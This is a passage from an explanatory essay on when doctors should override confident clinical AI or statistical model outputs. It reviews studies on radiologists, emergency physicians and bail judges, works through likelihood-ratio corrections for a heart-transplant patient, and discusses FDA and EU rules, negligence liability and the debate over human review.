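
When the radiologist and the AI disagreed, more than 90% of patients had no second scan within 30 days, and those who did probably had doctors who were still worried. A hospital could learn more by asking independent experts to reread a random sample of the original disputed scans without telling them what the AI or the radiologist had concluded. The original scan still shows a clot that treatment has since dissolved, and a random sample would include patients whose doctors saw no reason for a second scan.

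Death rates also don't show whether the overrides were right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged after the AI was introduced, and deaths within a year were similar (11.7% before and 11.8% after). But deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, more than chance would easily explain. The later period included the covid-19 pandemic, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, so the increase may have had nothing to do with the AI.

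### A test for information the model lacks

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing what would have happened after a different decision. They look for patients whose inputs to a model are identical. Any algorithm that uses only those inputs must give such patients the same risk. If physicians' decisions still predict which of them will do badly, the physicians must be using other information. The test has four steps:

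1. Pair up patients whose inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count how many of the physicians' decisions turned out to be wrong.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swap the two patients' decisions. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times. If the physicians had no extra information, the real number of errors should look like a typical result of the swapping. If it is lower than almost all of the swapped results, they probably had some.

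For example, a physician might see two patients with identical model inputs, admit one who turns out to need urgent treatment, and send home the other, who recovers. Both decisions were right, and swapping them would have been a mistake for each patient.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which ranges from 0 to 23 and is based on nine facts, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a decision to send a patient home as wrong if the patient died or had to be admitted within 30 days.

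| Who goes into hospital | Share admitted | Share of patients needing admission who were admitted | Share of other patients who went home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians decide | 86% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone with a score above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone with a score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% |

The score was arguably more accurate than the physicians. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have caught almost as many of the patients who needed a hospital, with fewer unnecessary admissions. But the physicians had information that was not in the score. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. It would have made no difference in the other pairs, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. If the physicians had no extra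 information, the 44 pairs would have split about evenly, and the chance of a split this uneven would be less than one in ten billion.

The physicians may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking an anticoagulant, which makes severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include this, and the patient's record may not mention it, but a physician can ask the patient.

The emergency physicians decided whether to admit a patient, but a specialist usually decided whether the patient needed an urgent procedure. This reduces but doesn't remove the risk that the admission decision produced the outcome used to judge it. An admitted patient may have a procedure they would have managed without at home, which would make the physicians look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't allow for decisions that change the outcome. The test also measures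 whether physicians have useful information, not whether their overrides improve on the score.

### Finding the patients for whom judgement helps

To use physicians' knowledge, a hospital would need to know which patients that knowledge helps. The same team tried to identify those patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024). When the researchers matched 2,893 of the bleeding patients exactly on the score's inputs, they got 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. They therefore used a method based on multicalibration to form seven broader groups, which simple decision trees could not usefully divide further.

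Physicians' decisions still helped predict outcomes within these groups. But adding those decisions to the predictions for the remaining 724 patients reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a significant improvement.

The researchers also considered rules that leave the decision to physicians in some groups and automate it in others. One rule left a single group to physicians and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who needed a hospital and 53.6% of those who didn't, while physicians admitted 99.7% and 77.0%. If 42% of the 724 patients needed admission, as in the full data, the rule would wrongly send home about 7 more patients than physicians did and avoid about 98 unnecessary admissions. It would fall short of the guideline standard for such rules, which is to catch at least 99% of the patients who need a hospital. It may also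 do worse on new patients, because the researchers chose it from 2,187 possible rules based on its results for these 724.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) applied similar reasoning in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, comparing eight algorithms with three radiologists at detecting atelectasis, a lung condition, on 500 chest X-rays. On average, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But among the 148 X-rays (29.6%) in which all eight algorithms reported atelectasis, the radiologists could partly separate the patients who had it from those who didn't.

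Extra information did not make the radiologists more accurate in that group. The published rates imply that the algorithms were right about 106 of the 148 patients, the ones who had atelectasis. The three radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107. One of them corrected 18 of the algorithms' false alarms but missed 17 real cases, so letting that radiologist override the algorithms would have added only one correct answer.

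The radiologist's opinion is more useful when combined with the algorithms' result. In this group, 72% of patients had atelectasis. The rate was 49% among the 35 patients this radiologist judged to be free of it and 79% among the rest. A doctor could use that difference to decide who needs another test, though it is too small to rule the condition out.

The study may slightly overstate how well the radiologists did, because the reference answers were the majority vote of five other radiologists, who may share their habits. But the three radiologists saw only the images, and a doctor who can also talk to the patient may have more to add.

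### Bail judges as a comparison

American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial face a similar choice, and their records have a severe form of the missing-outcome problem. If a judge detains someone, nobody can observe whether they would have missed a court date or committed a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a city where an algorithm recommends release or detention. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the paper assumed that none or all of the detained defendants would have offended or missed court.

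They narrowed this range by comparing judges, since the court assigns cases to them almost at random. The judges therefore see similar defendants, and the outcomes under those who release nearly everyone show roughly what would happen if every judge did. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate how the algorithm would have performed if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge.

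Judges overrode 18% of recommendations. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and 10% did better. The standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the share who did better could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this estimate is even less certain. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

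The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and treated the facts it used in much the same way. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also less likely to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted much.

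Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case in front of them. After hearing the case of a defendant who was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they became 5.6 percentage points less likely to release other defendants, while the better judges' release rate barely changed.

Angelova and colleagues cite some similar evidence from medicine. In a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of the physicians' departures from guidelines. But we can't assume that 90% of doctors override models badly, because the judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing and rarely asked the defendant anything, whereas a doctor can question and examine the patient.

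### Who overrides well, and for which patients

Seniority appears to be a poor guide to who overrides well. Experience did not predict which judges did better, and the lung-clot records show only that it had no clear relation to how often radiologists disagreed with the AI. How often someone overrides is also a poor guide, since the better and weaker judges did so at similar rates. The bail and bleeding studies both suggest that overriding well depends on having relevant information that the model lacks. For example, a doctor might keep the transplant recipient in hospital because surgeons cut the nerves to her heart. Keeping her there because another patient with a low score died last week would be more like the weaker judges' reactions.

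Clinicians' judgement can add the most when a model gives many patients the same answer but their outcomes differ, as with the 148 X-rays. Physicians admitted all the bleeding patients at highest risk, as the algorithm would have done, so their judgement added nothing for that group.

None of these studies reports how well clinicians override models for patients with rare comorbidities, and the test by Alur and colleagues would need far more data to show it. If 0.2% of 3,617 patients had transplanted hearts, that would be about seven people. Fewer than 1 in 20 of the matched pairs in the bleeding study provided evidence about the physicians' knowledge, so seven pairs would probably provide none.

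## When to override a confident output

We can't yet tell from hospital records how well doctors override models for heart-transplant recipients, so a doctor who doubts the 2% estimate has to work out whether this patient is an exception. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of an exception in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would now ignore the formula. It has no input for broken legs because they are rare, but the injury is easy to confirm and almost settles the question.

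Meehl thought real cases like this were uncommon, and warned that clinicians who felt free to make exceptions would make too many. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he found 16 to 20 studies comparing clinicians with formulas, and in all but one the formulas did about as well or better. In a later count of 136 studies, at most 5% favoured the clinicians' informal judgement. These comparisons cover all cases, so they don't show how well clinicians choose exceptions. The bail records offer more direct evidence, and suggest that most judges chose exceptions badly.

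Unnecessary overrides can easily do more harm than justified ones do good. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 900 right, and 10 of its 100 errors are true exceptions, where a fact the formula doesn't use shows that its prediction is wrong. Someone who reverses only those 10 predictions gets 910 right. If the same person also mistakes 100 ordinary cases for exceptions, and the formula is right in 91 of them, reversing those predictions corrects 9 errors and introduces 91, leaving only 828 right.

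A heart transplant resembles, in most ways, the broken leg in Meehl's example of when to override a statistical prediction. The doctor can confirm the transplant, the model doesn't take it as an input, and cardiologists already knew that the absence of chest pain is weaker evidence against a heart attack in recipients. But unlike the broken leg, it doesn't settle the outcome, because most breathless recipients are not having a heart attack. It is a reason to raise the estimated risk, and the doctor still has to decide whether the increase is large enough to justify overriding the model's output.

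### Comparing the doctor's errors with the model's

An override makes sense if, for patients like this one, the doctor's errors would do less harm on average than the model's. For either of them,

expected harm = (chance of a miss × harm of a miss) + (chance of a false alarm × harm of a false alarm)

If all errors are equally harmful, the decision to override depends only on whether the model or the doctor makes fewer of them. Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of ordinary patients and 15% of unusual ones, while doctors working alone are wrong for 25% of the unusual ones. The model's error rate is three times as high for unusual patients, but overriding it for all of them would still add 10 errors per 100 patients. A warning that a patient is unusual is therefore not enough to justify an override, because unusual patients are often hard for doctors too.

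The answer can change when one kind of error is worse. A hospital that tests everyone from a 5% risk in effect treats a missed heart attack as 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary test. Suppose the errors in the same 100 patients divide like this:

| | Missed heart attacks | Unnecessary tests | Total harm, counted in unnecessary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the model | 10 | 5 | 195 |
| Following the doctors | 2 | 23 | 61 |

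The doctors make more errors but do less than a third as much harm.

Nobody is likely to know these error rates for a group as small as transplant recipients, so a doctor has to ask why the model would be wrong. Knowing that a particular input is misleading gives the doctor a reason to expect to do better than the model, whereas a feeling that the patient is unusual does not. That knowledge also lets the doctor correct the estimate while still using the rest of the model's information about the patient.

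### Correcting the 2% estimate

The correction uses a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a finding occurs in patients with a condition than in those without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of patients having a heart attack have no chest pain, compared with 50% of other emergency patients. The likelihood ratio for having no pain is 10/50, or 0.2, so the model multiplies the odds of a heart attack by 0.2 when pain is absent. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Taking that step back out of the recipient's estimate gives:

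odds at 2% = 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.020

odds without the adjustment for pain = 0.020 / 0.2 = 0.10

probability = 0.10 / 1.10 = about 9%

This is slightly below the earlier 10%, which assumed a slightly larger subtraction for missing pain. At a hospital that tests patients at 5% or above, she now needs further tests.

The doctor doesn't need to know the exact ratio. Some recipients regain part of their nerve supply, so having no pain may still be weak evidence against a heart attack. If 70% of recipients having a heart attack feel no pain, compared with 90% of other breathless recipients, the ratio is 0.78 and her risk is 7%. Her risk stays above 5% as long as the ratio is greater than about 0.52. However, at a hospital that tests only patients whose risk is at least 10%, removing the adjustment would still leave her just below the threshold. The decision would then depend on how much the narrowing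 of her graft's arteries adds to her risk.

Corrections like this are safe only for facts the model has not already used. Anti-rejection drugs can damage the kidneys, and a doctor might want to raise the recipient's estimated risk because her kidneys work poorly. If poor kidney function doubles the odds of a heart attack and the model left it out, her estimated risk rises from 9% to 17%. But the model from Champetier and colleagues includes a kidney test among its inputs, so doubling the odds would count the same fact twice. Overlapping facts cause a similar problem. A transplanted heart beats faster at rest, so a model that uses pulse may already account for one effect of the transplant.

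Many machine-learning models don't apply the same ratio to every patient, so the doctor may not be able to look up the 0.2. If the software allows it, the doctor can get a rough upper estimate by rerunning the model with chest pain entered as present. Here 90% of patients having a heart attack have pain, compared with 50% of others, so the ratio for pain is 1.8 and the model would give about 16%. Her risk should lie between 2% and 16%, before any allowance for her graft's arteries. The doctor must not save the false entry in her record.

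### Five questions to ask in order

An emergency doctor seldom has time for these calculations, but can ask the questions behind them:

1. Is the patient within the model's intended use? If not, the doctor should assess her as if there were no model. Champetier and colleagues built theirs for people with acute chest discomfort, so it would not be suitable for a recipient without pain. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, describe what can happen when people ignore a model's purpose. INFLUENCE predicts whether breast cancer will return after curative treatment, but its use in choosing the first treatment led to inadequate recommendations.
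2. Did the model receive the decisive fact? The doctor should check the inputs for missing fields and wrong entries. If the model had a transplant field and learned from many recipients, it may already have made the correction.
3. Does the fact change this outcome? A transplant changes what missing chest pain indicates about the heart, but it has little bearing on whether an ankle is broken. The doctor should be able to give a reason that would apply equally to the next patient with the same history.
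4. Which error is worse? For the recipient, a missed heart attack could be fatal, while a second troponin test takes a few hours. The threshold should be higher if the next step is an angiogram, which can itself cause harm.
5. Can a test or a second opinion settle it? If so, the doctor doesn't yet have to choose between the model's judgement and their own.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) considers more formal ways for hospitals to settle such disagreements. A second physician can consider the context, but the consultation takes time and the second opinion may also be wrong. Involving the patient respects her autonomy, but she usually can't judge between her doctor and a model. Berz also suggests automatic review by another person in high-stakes care, particularly when the AI's confidence is low or it reports a high risk. The transplant recipient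 would meet neither condition, because the model predicts a low risk with high confidence. A hospital would need a separate trigger for review, such as any history of transplantation.

### Overriding towards more caution or less

A doctor who keeps the recipient in the department is overriding the output towards more caution, and needs fairly little evidence to do so. A new fact has to multiply the odds by only 2.6 to raise her risk from 2% to 5%. The extra test also shows whether the doctor was right.

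A model gives a man with long-standing kidney disease a 30% risk of heart attack because his troponin is raised. His doctor knows it was just as high at three visits over the past two years and thinks he can go home. To bring his risk below 5%, those earlier results would have to divide the odds by about eight. They are relevant, but a second test today would be better evidence that nothing new is happening. If he goes home and has a heart attack, the hospital may never hear about it. Overriding the model towards less caution therefore usually needs stronger evidence than overriding it towards more caution and, where possible, a second opinion.

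Always favouring the more cautious answer can also do harm, because every false alarm would then lead to a procedure. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst on ultrasound, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's result could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care, but a doctor who rejects it must justify not taking a biopsy, and the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer if the tool is right.

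In either case, the doctor should record the model's output and why they departed from it. For the transplant recipient, the note could be: "Model 2%, low risk. Heart transplant seven years ago, not among inputs. Absence of pain unreliable. Own estimate about 9%. Repeat troponin in three hours; transplant centre called." The hospital should add the outcome later. It should also keep the outputs that doctors followed, since reviewers could not tell from overrides alone whether doctors chose the right exceptions.

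### What clinicians want to know about a model's population

The first two questions are hard to answer if the developer doesn't disclose whom the model was meant for and which facts it uses. Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about the information that users need. Most wanted to be able to compare a patient with those in the development data. They asked where those patients came from, whom the developers had excluded and how common each type of patient was. One clinician wondered whether a model developed only on patients with one stage of cancer spread would suit someone at the next stage.

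Another clinician wanted to judge the model's reliability by how many patients the developers had used. That total can be misleading for an unusual patient, whose estimate may in effect rest on a few dozen people. The transplant recipient's doctor would learn more from reading that the model has no transplant field and that its validation study included 20 recipients, two of whom were having heart attacks.

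The clinicians found the AUROC hard to apply to a decision. Some preferred sensitivity and specificity at the threshold for treatment, and several participants suggested reporting the number of false positives and false negatives. The AI experts also wanted an uncertainty range to show when a patient was an edge case.

AI experts and clinicians agreed less about how strictly software should enforce its limits. Some AI experts wanted it to block predictions for patients outside its scope, but some clinicians preferred to decide for themselves, because a 72-year-old can be fitter than a patient in their sixties. They also disagreed about pop-up warnings, since people who see too many stop reading them.

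Mingels and colleagues showed participants three existing formats. Participants liked the first page of Model Facts best, a short summary written for clinicians, but it lacked the number of patients and the exclusion criteria. TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for research papers, included both but was too technical in places. Participants wanted a short summary inside the software, with details available on request. They were volunteers, and the clinicians all worked at specialised centres, so other doctors may have different priorities. The study didn't test whether better information leads to better overrides.

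### American and European rules

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA (2026), the Food and Drug Administration's guidance of 29 January, explains the conditions. For example, exempt software must not analyse medical images or ECG traces, and it must let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation for themselves so that they don't rely mainly on the output.

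The FDA recommends meeting the second condition with a plain-language description of the intended patients, the required inputs, the development data and the validation results. The description should identify groups in which performance is untested or highly variable, and help clinicians judge whether the data represent their patients. The software should also flag missing or unexpected values for the individual patient. These recommendations cover much of what the Dutch clinicians wanted.

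However, the hypothetical heart-attack model would not be exempt, because the FDA counts software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours as a device. The FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. The model would have to meet the requirements for devices, but the FDA wrote its detailed labelling advice for exempt software.

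The guidance isn't legally binding and has changed quickly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that a 6 January version replaced the 2022 one, which critics said added conditions not in the law. A 29 January version then replaced the 6 January one. In September, the official listing for FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) still showed the January guidance as final.

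The EU AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. Berz explains that the instructions for such a system must state its expected accuracy and the conditions that could affect that accuracy. Hospitals must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The Act requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard or override its output and remain aware of automation bias.

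Those duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. According to Berz, most of the Act's obligations apply from 2 August 2026, but the original timetable gave medical devices until August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a further delay to August 2028. Until the duties apply, makers of these devices have to follow the EU's existing medical device rules.

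### Liability for following and for overriding

A doctor could face a negligence claim either for following a wrong output or for rejecting a correct one. Berz examines both possibilities in English law, where courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, and whether that opinion has a logical basis. A doctor is not obliged to follow a model just because its average accuracy is better.

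Berz argues that a doctor should have to justify rejecting the output if regulators have approved the tool, an institution such as England's guideline body NICE has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave that result. General unease or a few bad experiences would not be enough, but evidence that the patient falls outside the group the developers designed the tool for could be. The transplant recipient's doctor has that evidence.

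A doctor who follows an endorsed tool is usually acting reasonably, but that defence weakens if the doctor uses the tool outside its intended scope, if nobody has validated it in the patient's group, or if other clinical evidence contradicts its output. Sending the recipient home solely because of the 2% estimate could therefore expose her doctor to more legal risk than keeping her for another test. The recipient would still have to prove that the decision harmed her.

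Doctors may also have to tell patients about a model's weaknesses. Berz thinks this duty could apply if a model is known to work less well in the patient's group, but perhaps not if the model hasn't been tested on that group. That distinction could discourage testing, because a hospital that never checks its model on transplant recipients has no poor result to disclose.

Missing records can count against a hospital. In one English case that Berz cites, an employer had not taken the noise measurements required by law, so the court viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably. In another, a call log was missing, but the court did not do the same because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz argues that courts could apply the same reasoning to missing records of AI outputs and of the doctor's reasons for accepting or rejecting them. Berz is extending older cases to a new technology, so judges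 may decide differently.

American policy also places much of the responsibility on the doctor. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 Federation of State Medical Boards policy that physicians "should be held accountable for any harms that occur" when they use AI. The policy acknowledges that a physician may be unable to explain how the AI reached its answer. As a professional standard, it does not settle how a court would divide the blame among the doctor, the hospital and the developer. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that liability for AI errors remains largely unaddressed.

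### The dispute over the clinician as safeguard

Toro-Tobon (*The BMJ*, May 2026) criticises the whole approach of having a clinician review and approve AI outputs, which the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend. Toro-Tobon argues that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention, and wrongly assumes that doctors can reliably find a complex system's errors. Abulibdeh makes a similar argument in *Who's really in the loop?* (*The Lancet*, 2026), describing the protection as more symbolic than real.

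*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, November 2026), a randomised study, gives the critics some support. In it, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 0%. Their accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% did so when asked. Physicians who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer did worse in the final stage than those who saw the answer first (52% against 65%).

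The physicians still did better than the AI in that final stage. Its answers were always wrong by then, so 58% accuracy means they rejected most of them. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and images, which would have made the task harder even without AI, and 38% of the participants were still in training. It is more worrying that few of them noticed the decline, because a doctor who doesn't realise a tool is failing has no reason to report it.

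Defenders of the clinician's role mostly emphasise responsibility. This does not answer the charge that doctors miss errors, because an accountable doctor can still fail to notice that a model is wrong. Owens reports that the American Medical Association regards human connection and clinical judgement as lasting duties of physicians. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes the argument of two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis but say that a human must weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of treatment and answer for the result.

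Others think doctors sometimes make the result worse. Owens describes an August 2026 opinion piece in *JAMA*, co-written by the former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel. It predicts that AI will probably be ready to do some, maybe many, medical tasks alone by 2030, and warns that keeping humans involved may lead to worse outcomes. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites studies in which AI alone did better on complex reasoning tasks than doctors who had access to it, but accepts that these tasks don't cover the breadth of medical practice. Such comparisons also report averages, so a doctor could still do better than the AI for transplant recipients.

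*The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can outperform physicians only if it sometimes contradicts them. Physicians have no established method for handling those contradictions, and the paper suggests structured protocols. The five questions above could serve as one, but they would need a trial that measures how often physicians reject correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

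Toro-Tobon's criticism applies most strongly to errors that doctors can't detect at the bedside, such as a falsely high pulse oximeter reading. The developer or the hospital has to find those errors through testing. A doctor can learn about a heart transplant by asking, but needs the developer or the hospital to disclose that the model has no field for it.
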